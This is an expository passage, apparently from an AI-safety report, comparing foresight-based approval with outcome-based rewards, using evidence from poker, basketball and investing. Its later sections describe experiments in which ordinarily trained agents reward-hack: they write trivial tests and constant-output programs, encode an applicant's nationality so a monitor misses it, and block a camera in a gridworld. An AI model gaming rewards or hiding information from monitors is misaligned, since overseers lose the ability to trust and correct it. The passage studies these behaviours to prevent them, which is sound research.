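One of these abilities is resisting hindsight bias. Calvillo and Rutchick (2013), in *Domain Knowledge and Hindsight Bias among Poker Players*, found that people who rated their own poker expertise more highly showed less of the bias. In a second experiment, they tested poker knowledge directly. More knowledgeable players showed less bias in a memory design, where people try to recall an estimate they made before learning the result. Knowledge made no difference in a hypothetical design, where people learn the result first and then say what they would have estimated without it, as in Fischhoff's experiment.

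An overseer giving hindsight feedback who first sees a plan together with its result is in the same position as people in the hypothetical design, where poker knowledge did not help. Expertise can even make hindsight bias worse. In *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias* (Knoll and Arkes, 2016), people read an essay about baseball and then answered questions as if they had not read it. The more they knew about baseball, the less they were able to ignore the essay.

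Estimating the odds before the result is known is closer to what advance approval requires. In *Experienced poker players differ from inexperienced poker players in estimation bias* (2010), Linnet, Gebauer and colleagues showed 50 hands to five experienced players and four beginners. For each hand, players saw two private cards and three shared ones, estimated their chance of beating a single opponent by picking one of ten ranges, and chose whether to play or fold. They received no feedback and had no money at stake. The researchers calculated the true odds by simulating each hand 10 million times.

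| Average error in the estimated chance of winning | Experienced players | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| All hands | Overestimated by 2.4 percentage points | Underestimated by 6.4 percentage points |
| Hands they chose to play | Overestimated by 6.6 percentage points | Underestimated by 6.5 percentage points |

The experienced players' estimates were closer to the truth overall, but these players were too optimistic about the hands they played. Selection could explain some of this optimism, as with the top-scoring plans in the worked example, because players are more likely to play hands they overestimate. Linnet and colleagues suggest another explanation, that experienced players may have won with similar hands before, sometimes only because an opponent folded. If so, lucky results would have distorted their later forecasts.

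The study had nine participants, so it is weak evidence about poker players in general. All the experienced players were men and all the beginners were women, so experience may not explain the difference between the groups.

### Keeping bad luck out of the next decision

Even poker players who know the odds may play differently after a loss. When players tilt, as they call it, they become angry and bet recklessly after an unlucky loss or a long losing streak. In a survey that Palomäki and colleagues describe, 88% of players said they had tilted severely at least once in the past six months, and 24% said it had happened more than ten times. Players interviewed for another study often described their bad luck as an injustice. Analyses of millions of online hands also show that players take more risks when they are losing and play cautiously when they are winning.

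Experienced poker players report being less emotional about losses and dwelling on them less. Palomäki and colleagues point out that no study has followed players over time, so practice may teach emotional control, or people without it may stop playing. Experience can also inflate confidence. In one study they cite, time spent playing online was more closely related to how skilled players thought they were than to their measured skill.

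An overseer has less reason to feel cheated by a failed software project than a poker player who has lost money. But a run of failures could still make an overseer too strict or too eager for a quick recovery, even if they rate each new plan before seeing its result.

Serious players partly correct for this by posting hands on online forums, decision by decision, and asking others to criticise their play. Some post winning hands that they suspect they played badly. If the post leaves out the result, the other players must judge each decision without knowing the outcome, as an overseer does when approving an action in advance. Palomäki and colleagues regard such discussions as a form of deliberate practice, but they cite no trial of how much it improves judgment.

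### Subtracting luck by calculation

When the odds are known, players can use arithmetic to remove some of the luck from a result. *Luck vs. skill in poker* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, includes a definition of luck and skill by Rick Schoenberg, who wrote a textbook on poker probability. A player's equity is their expected share of the pot. Schoenberg counts equity gained during the betting as skill and equity gained during the deal as luck.

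Suppose Ann holds the aces of spades and hearts. The shared cards are the king and nine of diamonds, the four of clubs and the two of spades, with one card to come. The pot is \$100. Ben bets his last \$100, and Ann calls (matches the bet), which brings the pot to \$300. Ben turns over the seven and six of diamonds. He needs a fifth diamond to make a flush, which would beat Ann's pair of aces.

Of the 44 unseen cards, nine are diamonds, so Ann wins with the other 35. Her expected share of the pot is

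$$\frac{35}{44}\times\$300=\$238.64$$

Her call cost \$100, so it gained \$138.64 on average compared with folding. If a diamond comes, she gets nothing, and someone who judges by results will call her decision a mistake. Expected-value adjustment credits her with \$238.64 whichever card comes.

This removes only the luck of the last card. Ann could not see Ben's cards when she called. If he had held two nines, he would have had three of a kind, and only the two remaining aces could have won her the hand. Her share would have been \$13.64, and the same call would have lost \$86.36 on average. If these were the only two hands Ben could have held, calling was right as long as the chance that he held the diamonds was above 38%. Ann couldn't work out that chance by counting cards, because it depends on how Ben plays. Grading her by the cards Ben turned over would still judge her on information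 she didn't have.

Palomäki and colleagues suggest instead comparing players' decisions with those of the best poker programs. This would not require knowing the result or the opponent's cards. As of 2020, they knew of nobody who had tried it.

### AIVAT and the use of imperfect forecasts

Burch and colleagues developed a more general correction called the action-informed value assessment tool, or AIVAT. It needs a value function, which here means any rule that estimates how good a situation is for a player. For the chance events in a hand, the correction is

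$$\text{adjusted result}=v+\sum_{k}\big(\mathbb{E}[u_k]-u_k(o_k)\big)$$

Here $v$ is what the player actually won, and $o_k$ is the outcome of the $k$-th chance event, such as the last card. The value function's estimate after that outcome is $u_k(o_k)$, and $\mathbb{E}[u_k]$ is its average estimate over all possible outcomes. A lucky card makes the bracket negative, and an unlucky one makes it positive.

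The estimates don't have to be right. Suppose a rough value function estimates Ann's share at \$50 after a diamond and \$250 after any other card, when the true figures are \$0 and \$300. Its average estimate before the card is \$209.09. If a diamond comes, her adjusted result is 0 + 209.09 − 50 = \$159.09.

| Last card | Chance | What Ann collects | Adjusted, exact estimates | Adjusted, rough estimates |
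|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 9 in 44 | \$0 | \$238.64 | \$159.09 |
| Any other card | 35 in 44 | \$300 | \$238.64 | \$259.09 |
| Average | | \$238.64 | \$238.64 | \$238.64 |

Exact estimates remove all the luck of the last card. The rough estimates leave a third of the spread, but the average is still correct, because each bracket averages zero whatever the estimates are. Burch and colleagues prove this for the whole method, so players cannot improve their average score by changing their style to suit the value function.

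AIVAT also removes the luck in a program's own random choices. Good poker requires some randomness, so a program might bluff 30% of the time in a certain situation, and it is unlucky if it bluffs when the opponent has a strong hand. If evaluators know the program's strategy, they can treat its choices as chance events, like the deal of the cards. They can also average over the other private cards the program could have held, because the opponent couldn't see its cards and would have acted the same way.

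In a test with a million simulated two-player hands, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 25.96 chips per hand to 8.10, so an evaluator would need about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation to 21.29, which would save about a third of the hands. Most of the benefit came from knowing the program's strategy, which nobody knows for a human player.

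Correcting for luck can change whether a player appears to be winning or losing. The AI program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against five professionals at a time. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give its raw result as a loss of 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. After correction with AIVAT, the result was a win of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

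The guarantee holds only if evaluators choose the value function before they see the data. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule with the Pluribus hands. By tuning the estimates afterwards, they could make any of the 14 players appear to have won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance either way. When they tuned the estimates only to minimise the remaining variation, all 14 players appeared to win about 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain in poker is another's loss. Overseers who adjust their standards after seeing results could likewise justify almost any verdict.

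A bad value function can also add noise. Kim and Sandholm trained one on a small sample, and it raised the standard error for Pluribus from 8.8 to 9.9. Giving less weight to hands where the function was uncertain lowered the error to 7.5.

AIVAT uses forecasts only to remove luck from a result, so errors in them add noise but no bias, whereas under MONA the forecast is the reward and a forecaster's bias goes straight into training. AIVAT's approach would be an attractive way to use a fallible overseer, but someone must know the probability of each chance event. That is possible with a deck of cards or a simulator but not with a customer's reaction to an email. The calculation also starts from the recorded result, so an agent that can tamper with the record would still gain by doing so, and rewarding earlier steps with the adjusted result would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacking.

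### Basketball coaches after narrow losses

Basketball provides a large natural experiment on whether experts show outcome bias in their own work, a question on which poker research offers little evidence. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, examined whether professional coaches treat the two results alike when choosing starting players for the next game.

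Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that across more than 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17% more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet the result was almost no guide to how good a team was, because teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had nearly the same record over the five games before and the five games after.

Coaches also change their line-ups after narrow wins. BYU's press release *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again* says they did so after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. That is a larger relative difference than 17%, perhaps because the two accounts define a narrow result differently. Using a model, the researchers estimated that these hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season. They also found that coaches reacted too little to narrow wins, particularly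 in games they should have won easily.

The opponents' free throws provide a cleaner test, because a coach can do little about whether they go in. In February 2010 the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 free throws, the Los Angeles Clippers made 22 of 24, and the Pistons lost by six points. If both teams had made the usual 75%, the Pistons would have won by four or five. This is the same kind of adjustment as giving Ann her expected share of the pot. Coaches don't fully make this adjustment. Ideally, opponents' free-throw shooting would have no effect on line-up changes, but when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the chance of a change rose slightly, by about half a percentage point.

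*Replication* (2023) reproduces the main finding, a jump in line-up changes, in the NBA, women's professional basketball, college basketball and professional American football, although the effect has weakened over time in some cases.

Coaches are full-time specialists with a lot at stake and dozens of games a season to learn from, so this is better evidence about experts than short written cases. But the coaches may not be making a mistake from their own point of view, since a coach who changes nothing after a loss may look complacent to the team's owners. Jedelhauser, Flepp and Meier (2024) found that luck, especially bad luck, affects dismissal decisions, and more strongly under pressure to perform. An overseer whose employer judges them by results would have a similar reason to approve plans that are easy to defend if they fail.

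### When an overseer's intuition deserves trust

Coaches get clear feedback every few days and still overreact to it, so feedback alone does not produce good judgment. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein described when an expert's intuition can be trusted. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors in judgment, and Klein had studied experts, such as firefighters, who decide well under pressure. They agreed that, however confident the expert is, the environment must be regular enough for visible cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

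Chess meets both conditions. Palomäki and colleagues call poker a "medium-validity" environment, because its rules are fixed but good decisions lead reliably to good results only over the long run. Feedback in poker is prompt but misleading, since bad calls often win.

Of the tasks an AI might do, short programming jobs come closest to meeting the conditions, because similar bugs recur and a reviewer can find out within minutes whether the code works. The same is true of many single actions on a computer, such as filling in a form. Research proposals do worse on both counts, since projects take weeks or months and their results depend partly on luck and execution. A company's ten-year strategy barely meets the conditions, because few similar cases exist and the results arrive too late for the person who approved it to learn from them.

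This is a problem for advance approval, because overseers learn to judge best where outcomes are quick and plentiful, and those are also the settings where noise affects outcome rewards least. Approval can still be worth using there if the agent can tamper with the outcomes. Overseers could practise on work by people or other AI systems, where they can trust the results, and then rate the agent's plans in advance. An AI overseer could get far more practice than a person. For example, Wen and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 pairs of research ideas.

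Training can also undermine the first condition, as Goodhart's law predicts. If overseers reward detailed risk sections because careful people write them, an agent can learn to write them for bad plans too, and the cue stops predicting success. Poker players face the same problem when an opponent works out which cues they rely on. But players can check their reads when they see an opponent's cards at the end of a hand. An overseer who never checks results may not notice that the cue has stopped working.

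## Evidence from investing on judgments made before returns are known

Investing offers evidence on two ways of judging, because some investment professionals approve a manager or a young company on its prospects, while others go mainly by past returns. They make these judgments constantly and with a lot of money at stake. A pension fund that hires an investment manager waits years for the returns, and even then it can't calculate how much of them came from luck, whereas a poker player can work out the odds after a hand.

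### Consultants' recommendations of fund managers

Pension fund trustees are often not investment specialists, so many pay consultants to advise them on which fund managers to hire. Consultants study how managers choose investments and put each fund on a buy, hold or sell list, according to how well they expect it to do against a benchmark such as a market index. They approve the funds on the buy list before later returns are known, although they do know the funds' past returns.

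Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez (2013), in *Picking winners*, studied consultants' recommendations of actively managed US share funds from 1999 to 2011, using an annual survey that 29 consultants answered in an average year. By 2011, the surveyed consultants had 90% of the worldwide market. They could choose from about 1,900 funds a year, and roughly one fund in five had at least one recommendation.

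Past returns had little to do with which funds the consultants recommended. A fund at the top of the ranking for recent returns received half a recommendation more than a fund at the bottom. The consultants also scored managers on "soft" investment factors, such as having capable portfolio managers and a consistent philosophy, and a top score on these went with six more recommendations than a bottom score. For effective presentations to consultants, the difference was 1.2 recommendations, more than twice the difference for past returns. However, consultants may have given high marks for everything to managers they already liked, so these figures don't prove that a better presentation wins recommendations.

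Clients followed the consultants' advice. A fund that went from no recommendations to recommendations from all of them could expect about \$2.4 billion in extra money the next year.

The recommended funds returned 7.13% a year before fees, 1.00 percentage point less than the other funds, and the shortfall was largest among the funds with the most recommendations. Size seems to explain the difference, because recommended funds were about five times as large as the others and large funds tended to do worse. After adjusting for size, Jenkinson and colleagues found no significant difference in returns.

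Some of the other funds may have been too small or too new for a consultant to recommend. Jenkinson and colleagues therefore compared funds that had just gained recommendations with funds that had just lost them, since consultants knew about both. The newly recommended funds did no better over the next one or two years. CFA Institute's *Picking Winners* (2017), a digest of the published version of the study, likewise reports no evidence that the recommendations added value. The survey combined all the consultants' answers, so a few consultants may have had skill that doesn't show up in the average.

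### Why consultants did not notice

A later study, *Virtual Reality* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), examined individual consultants using records that the British financial regulator had obtained from three of the largest firms. Between 2006 and 2015, the funds these firms recommended returned 0.20 points a year less than other funds of the same type, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In their marketing, the three firms claimed that their recommendations beat the benchmark by an average of 1.73 points a year.

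Cookson and colleagues traced much of this difference to how the firms measured performance. Professional funds as a group beat their benchmarks before fees, so a consultant who picked funds at random would also appear skilled. One firm counted only funds that had kept its top rating for the whole period, usually five years, which left out many of those it had dropped during that time. Another practice was to include returns from before a fund joined the database, although managers are more likely to submit past returns when they are good.

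These choices greatly affected how successful the recommendations looked. One consultant claimed that 88% of its recommended funds beat their benchmarks over five years. Cookson and colleagues found that about 52% of recommended funds beat the median fund in the same category. Funds that consultants had told clients to leave beat their benchmarks by as much as the recommended funds did.

An overseer could make the same mistake by checking only whether approved plans succeed. If most plans in a field succeed, even a careless overseer will have a good record. Comparing approved plans with rejected ones would show whether the overseer can tell good plans from bad ones.

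The recommendations may have had some value that average returns don't capture. Recommended funds stayed slightly closer to their benchmarks, which appeals to trustees who fear an embarrassing loss. Jenkinson and colleagues also suggest that trustees may use a consultant's advice to defend their decisions, and that consultants may prefer large, well-known managers because they are easier to justify afterwards. If so, consultants' recommendations depended partly on how easy a choice would be to defend if it did badly.

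### Start-up ideas summarised on paper

Experts did better at judging start-ups in a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose Venture Mentoring Service gives free advice to people with business ideas. A staff member summarizes each new idea briefly in a standard form, with little information about the founders. About 144 volunteer mentors, mostly experienced entrepreneurs and executives, then receive the summary and decide whether they want to work with the venture.

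Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed*, used the share of mentors interested in a venture as its rating. Of the 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012, 22.4% had started making regular sales as of 2014. Ventures that attracted one standard deviation more interest were 5.4 percentage points more likely to have done so, or 3.8 points after adjusting for factors such as industry, patents and the founder's background.

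This is a weak relationship. A yes-or-no outcome with a 22.4% success rate has a standard deviation of 0.417, so the larger figure corresponds to a correlation of about

$$\frac{0.054}{\sqrt{0.224\times 0.776}}\approx 0.13$$

In the worked example, the imaginary overseer's judgments had a correlation of 0.71 with true worth. Part of the gap arises because a yes-or-no outcome does not show how well each venture did, and because luck affects whether a good idea sells.

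The ratings predicted sales in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, especially when the idea came from academic research or the founders had already applied for a patent or similar protection. Scott and colleagues found no significant relationship for consumer websites, business software and consumer products, possibly because a page can convey why a medical device should work, while a consumer app's success depends mostly on how people respond to it. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020), a published version of the study, covers 537 ventures in high-growth industries.

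Most of the ratings' predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry, and mentors without doctorates predicted success while those with doctorates did not. But few specialists rated each venture, so their combined opinion was bound to be noisier. Scott and colleagues suspect that the ratings predicted success because they pooled the views of a large and varied group.

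Two features make this an unusually clean test of advance judgment. First, a high rating could do little to cause the success it predicted, because founders never learned how many mentors were interested and popular ventures didn't start with a larger team of mentors. An investor's approval, by contrast, comes with money that can help a venture succeed. Second, the founders didn't write the summaries, so they had less opportunity to win people over with a pitch.

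Developers could copy the second feature by having a separate model rewrite an agent's plans in a standard form before the overseer sees them. This would remove polish but not false promises. Si's team also put all its research proposals into one style, and reviewers still expected too much of the AI ideas.

Regular sales are a weak test of success, since a business can sell something every month and still lose money. Mentors were also choosing what they wanted to work on, which isn't quite the same as forecasting success.

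### What venture investors' scores predicted

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and make most of their profit from a few of them. Kerr and colleagues, cited by Scott and colleagues, found that 55% of American start-ups that received venture funding between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while 6% produced about half of all the returns. A firm that can spot hopeless companies but not exceptional ones would miss most of the profit.

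*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the records of one Chicago firm that considered 8,815 deals with very young companies between 2015 and 2021. The firm studied and scored 366 of them and invested in 114. By March 2024, 32% of the companies it backed had raised more than \$10 million in venture funding, compared with 15% of those it scored and turned down and roughly 10% of all those it considered. Because the comparison includes rejected companies, it avoids the main problem with evidence from grant reviews.

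The firm scored each company separately on its team, market, product and prospects of a sale or further funding. The team score best predicted whether a company would raise at least \$1 million, but it didn't predict whether a company would raise more than \$10 million or survive. The market and product scores predicted both of those outcomes better, although all the results were noisy. Impressive founders may help a company persuade the next investor without making the business better. Jang and Kaplan note that two machine-learning studies, Davenport (2022) and Lyonnet and Stern (2025), also concluded that venture investors give founders too much weight.

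Their measure of success has a similar weakness, because raising money requires the approval of other investors, who may share the same tastes. The measure did track profit to some extent: by the end of 2022, the median investment in a company that raised at least \$10 million was worth three times what the firm had paid, while the median for the rest was worth only what it had cost. The firm's money and reputation may also have helped the companies it chose. One firm in the American Midwest also can't represent all investors.

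Kerr and colleagues (2014) had earlier found no relationship between the scores a successful venture firm gave companies and how its investments in them turned out. They could study only the companies the firm had funded, which had already passed its screening. The two findings are compatible if investors can separate promising companies from poor ones but can't rank the promising ones.

Hindsight can also distort research on such judgments. Jang and Kaplan point out that Davenport relied on a database that describes companies as they are now, not as they looked when investors made their choices. A model that uses later information may make bad investments look predictable when nobody could have predicted them at the time.

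### Hiring winners and dismissing losers

Pension funds that choose managers by their returns make the opposite mistake. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examined the decisions of 3,400 pension funds and similar institutions between 1994 and 2003. The institutions tended to hire managers who had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, but those managers failed to beat it after they were hired. The table gives figures from an earlier draft of the paper, as reported in LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers*. Each figure is a total return over three years, relative to the market or another benchmark.

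| Managers | Three years before the decision | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Hired to invest in US shares | +12.0% | +0.7% |
| Hired to invest in international shares | +15.5% | +9.8% |
| Dismissed for poor returns | No statistically significant shortfall | +4.3% |

Luck alone could produce most of the drop for US shares. Suppose that managers' true ability to beat the market varies with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point a year around an average of zero, and that luck shifts each year's return with a standard deviation of 5 points. A manager who has gained 12 points on the market over three years should then gain, over the next three, about

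$$12\times\frac{1^2}{1^2+5^2/3}\approx 1.3\ \text{points}$$

The hired managers may therefore have been slightly better than average, as their records suggested, but most of the past performance that pension funds hired them for was luck. With this much luck in returns, an advantage of one percentage point a year would take 100 years to reach two standard errors, the threshold in the poker example.

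Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase* reports that three years after the change, the dismissed managers were 3.3 points ahead of their benchmarks and the hired ones 1 point ahead. Luck alone does not explain this difference, because it should have left the dismissed managers slightly behind the hired ones. *The Futility of the Chase* also describes research by Scott Stewart and colleagues on 7,000 managers between 1985 and 2000. The best managers of the previous year attracted almost twice as much new money as the worst, then trailed them by 1.9 points a year over the next three years.

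Some of this reversal may have occurred because a style of investing that does well for a few years can become overpriced and then do badly. The new money may also have made the hired managers' funds too large. Neither explanation would mean that the dismissed managers were more skilled. International shares are a partial exception, because managers hired for good returns there stayed well ahead. Past results can therefore be informative in some markets.

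In a subsample of 660 matched decisions, institutions would have earned more on average by keeping the managers they dismissed, even before counting the cost of switching. A consultant quoted by Institutional Investor put that cost at 2% to 5% of the money moved.

### Friends and past winners

Both returns and familiarity can sway an institution in the same decision. Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2023), in *Choosing Investment Managers*, examined 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 American institutions between 2002 and 2017. They compared each hired manager with those the institution could have hired instead, meaning others who offered the same kind of investment in the same year.

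An average candidate had about a 1% chance of getting the job. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter of past performance raised that chance by about 29%, and a personal connection at the institution raised it by 18%. Neither led to better investments. Over the next three years, the hired managers returned 0.93 points less than the other candidates. Public pension funds accounted for all the shortfall, while the other institutions did about as well as if they had picked at random.

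Goyal and colleagues found no sign that connections helped institutions learn which managers were good, and connected managers didn't charge lower fees. The study can't rule out other benefits, such as the reassurance of hiring someone familiar.

### Experiments with investors and bankers

Pension funds might have sensible reasons to follow returns, because they can't see everything a manager does. König-Kersting and colleagues ruled out this explanation in three experiments, reported in *Good decision vs. good results*. An agent made a risky investment for another person, the principal, who could see exactly what the agent had done. Chance then determined the result.

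The outcome still strongly affected how principals rated and paid their agents, even when principals had told the agent how much they wanted to invest. An agent could therefore presumably follow instructions and still lose part of the reward through bad luck. Some principals may have paid more after a good outcome because they wanted to share the windfall, but that would not explain why they were also more satisfied with the agent. The experiments extend Baron and Hershey's results from ratings to pay, but they don't show how large the effect is when professionals supervise real managers over several years.

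Hindsight bias can also make investors underestimate risk. Suppose an investor forecasts a return of 5% and the actual return is 15%. The forecast was off by 10 percentage points, but if the investor later remembers forecasting 12%, it will seem to have been off by only 3. After many such false memories, the investor will think the market is much more predictable than it is.

In *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*, Biais and Weber tested whether hindsight bias affects how people judge risk and how well they invest. Among 66 students in Mannheim, the bias lowered estimates of volatility, the usual measure of how much prices move. Among 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, those with more of the bias performed worse, and differences in experience or overconfidence did not explain the link. The banker result is a correlation, so some other trait could have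 caused both the bias and the poor performance.

### How far the lesson carries over to AI training

Institutions that chase returns reward luck. Because luck is random, they end up with roughly average managers and pay the costs of switching. Consultants' recommendations seem to reward presentation, reputation and size. Consultants may share a bias towards good presentations, and every manager can learn to exploit it. The most widely recommended funds did worst, which is consistent with a shared bias, although the funds' size may be the real reason.

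None of these studies directly compared rewarding foresight with rewarding outcomes, since consultants knew past returns and pension funds also considered reputation. Share markets also differ from most AI tasks in ways that make any judge seem unskilled.

| Feature | Investing | AI tasks with delayed results |
|---|---|---|
| Time until results | Usually years | Weeks to years |
| Who describes the plan | Often someone who earns money if the judge approves | Often the agent that earns the reward |
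| Competition | Other investors bid up the price of anything that looks good | Usually none, since a bug fix works however many people know about it |
| Effect of approval on the result | New money can make a fund too large, or help a start-up survive | Usually small |
| Differences in quality | Small among professional funds, large among start-ups | Often large |
| Results of rejected options | Visible for funds, and partly for start-ups | Unknown unless someone carries them out |

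Competition is the main reason these results may not carry over to AI training. If a share is obviously a good buy, its price has probably already risen, so even excellent judges of companies may struggle to beat the market. The consultants' poor record is therefore only weak evidence that overseers would judge a software design badly. The record is more relevant to plans for trading or launching a product, where rivals can respond.

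Most of these studies measured returns before fees and still found no benefit from the recommendations, so fees matter less to the comparison. Clients did have to pay for the advice, on top of fund fees of typically about half a percent a year.

The start-up studies are closer to many AI tasks, because the ideas differ greatly in value and approval came before anyone knew the results. They suggest that advance ratings can be informative, particularly about technical merit, but much less so than an overseer would need to choose reliably between two plausible plans.

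An overseer's rejections are also easy to check in investing, because funds report their returns even if no consultant recommends them. To make the same check, an AI developer would have to carry out some of the plans its overseer rejected.

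## Experiments that train AI systems on foresight or hindsight

In a training experiment, researchers can leave the true measure of success out of the reward, then use it to check whether the AI did what they wanted. Farquhar and colleagues ran such experiments to compare MONA with ordinary training, and concluded that the reward for an action should not depend on its results. Liang and colleagues compared ratings given before and after a simulated result, and concluded that ratings should be given after it.

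### Coding with self-written tests

In MONA's main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash trained on 649 coding problems, writing ten tests and then a program for each. Each problem also came with 10 to 20 reliable tests, which the researchers used to measure real success but never to reward the model. The model could already solve such problems, so to leave room for improvement, they told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried.

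The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Under ordinary training, an agent that wrote tests scoring 0.1 lower therefore lost only 0.01 of reward, and it gained reward overall if those tests raised the program's pass rate by more than one percentage point. The weighting doesn't change which tests MONA rewards most, because MONA compares tests only with other tests.

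After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes, but the ordinary agent had begun to write narrower tests. For example, one task was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent's tests covered only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent's tests also covered whole sentences and single letters.

By about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same easy test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on programs that returned the same value for every input.

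The MONA agent's programs did better on the reliable tests, but the ordinary agent earned more recorded reward, so a developer who could see only that reward would have chosen the ordinary agent.

The penalty for long programs probably encouraged the hack. Returning a list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which reduced the agent's penalty by 0.016. The penalty was meant to discourage hard-coding, the single-step hack that MONA does not prevent. MIRI reports that current agents often cheat this way.

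### Loan decisions

In the loan setting, where the agent decides from its own summary of an application, a second model penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that comparing income with expenses gives the recorded answer 70% of the time, while nationality gives it every time. A decision earns 1 if it matches the recorded answer and −1 if it doesn't, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

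$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

The MONA agent reached roughly this limit. The ordinary agent went well above it, although the monitoring model almost never flagged its summaries. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. This sharply reduced the ordinary agent's reward but not the MONA agent's, so only the ordinary agent was using nationality. It had learned to pass the information from one step to the next in a form the monitor missed.

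This is good evidence that cutting the link between steps prevents the hack, but weak evidence about the value of foresight. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the ordinary agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suspect earlier training had already taught the model not to mention nationality, in which case the monitor's score made little difference.

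Filan asked Lindner why the MONA agent's summaries were useful when the agent wasn't rewarded for helping the later decision. Lindner guessed that each application contains only five to ten relevant facts, so a short summary naturally covers most of them. An agent planning a research project would depend far more on good approval.

Filan also pointed out that MONA still rewards the decision step for using any trace of nationality left in a summary by accident. Lindner thought the model might find such traces with stronger training.

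Multi-step hacking does not always appear, even when it would earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, a setting they left out of their main results. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but always went back to bidding up to their limits, so MONA had no hack to prevent. Agents trained with MONA also bid up to their limits.

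### Approval from a frozen model's results

An overseer who doubts their own forecasts might prefer to run a trial. The researchers tried this with the loan task by giving the agent's summary to a frozen copy of the model, which then decided on the loan. They used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. Training was still myopic because the agent's own later decision did not affect the reward for its summary.

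Hacking returned. When the researchers changed an applicant's nationality, the agent's loan decisions changed too.

The agent cannot work out a code with its later self, because the copy is frozen and cannot learn one. But the copy's answers already depended on how a summary was written, and the agent learned to write summaries that led the copy to the recorded answer.

In a related check, the researchers gave a frozen model the summaries that the ordinary agent wrote at different points in training. Early on, the frozen model earned nearly as much reward from them as the agent did, so the trick also needed little coordination between the steps at the start of ordinary training. By the end, the agent earned much more than the frozen model because it had learned to read its own summaries.

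A person who imagines the future instead of simulating it could make the same mistake. Filan described a dangerous middle level of foresight, at which the overseer foresees that a plan will produce a high reward but not how the agent will get it. For example, an AI might propose setting up a company, and the overseer might correctly predict large profits without noticing that they depend on something shady. An overseer with less foresight wouldn't expect the reward and so wouldn't approve the plan because of it, while one with more would also see the bad way of getting it and reject the plan.

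Lindner thought this combination unlikely in a person but possible in a prediction market. It may be more common than he suggests, because people often approve of delegating a task when they can predict the result but not the method. A manager who hires an aggressive sales agency expects more sales and may never ask how the agency gets them.

### The gridworld with a camera

The language-model settings had only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a gridworld, a simulated board of 16 squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. The board contains two boxes and a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent earns a point for every box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. It can therefore earn more by blocking the camera's view with one box and then getting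 both into the hole.

If the honest route takes 10 steps and the hack takes 30, the honest route earns 0.90 and the hack earns 1.70. The designers' scoring, which the agent never sees, subtracts a point for the second box instead of adding one, so the hack scores −0.30.

With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera. For MONA, the researchers worked out a perfect solution to the intended task and used that solution's value in each situation as the approval. The agent trained with this ideal approval learned to push in one box.

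MONA might have succeeded only because the agent never discovered the hack. To rule this out, the researchers trained another agent that initially always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. MONA can therefore work on an agent that already uses a hack, at least when approval is perfect.

### What happened when approval was less accurate

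In the gridworld, the researchers also added random errors to the approval, drawing them from a bell curve with an average of zero and varying their typical size. As the errors grew, the MONA agent completed the task less often.

This happens because a move towards finishing the task leaves the agent two steps better off than a move away from it, a difference of only 0.02 points. If the error in each situation's approval has a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels tested, the better move gets higher approval only about 50.6% of the time. Approval this noisy gives the agent almost no guidance about ordinary moves, although it can still help prevent larger mistakes.

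Very noisy approval also led to more hacking than no approval. That makes sense if each situation kept the same random error throughout training, because some steps towards the hack would then have looked good every time.

These errors were random, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a human overseer who is easy to persuade or makes systematic mistakes. If a hack needs six preparatory steps and an overseer is equally likely to overrate or underrate each one, the overseer will overrate all six only once in 64 cases. But an overseer who doesn't understand what the camera is for might overrate all six, and a persuasive agent could look for the steps that such an overseer misjudges most.

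### Looking more than one step ahead

Developers don't have to choose between a single step and the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a variant in which the agent gets credit for its rewards over a limited number of steps, followed by approval for the position it has reached. If that number is $h$, training looks for

$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tau}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+h-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^{I}(s_j,\pi(s_j))+r^{A}(s_{i+h},\pi(s_{i+h}))\Big]$$

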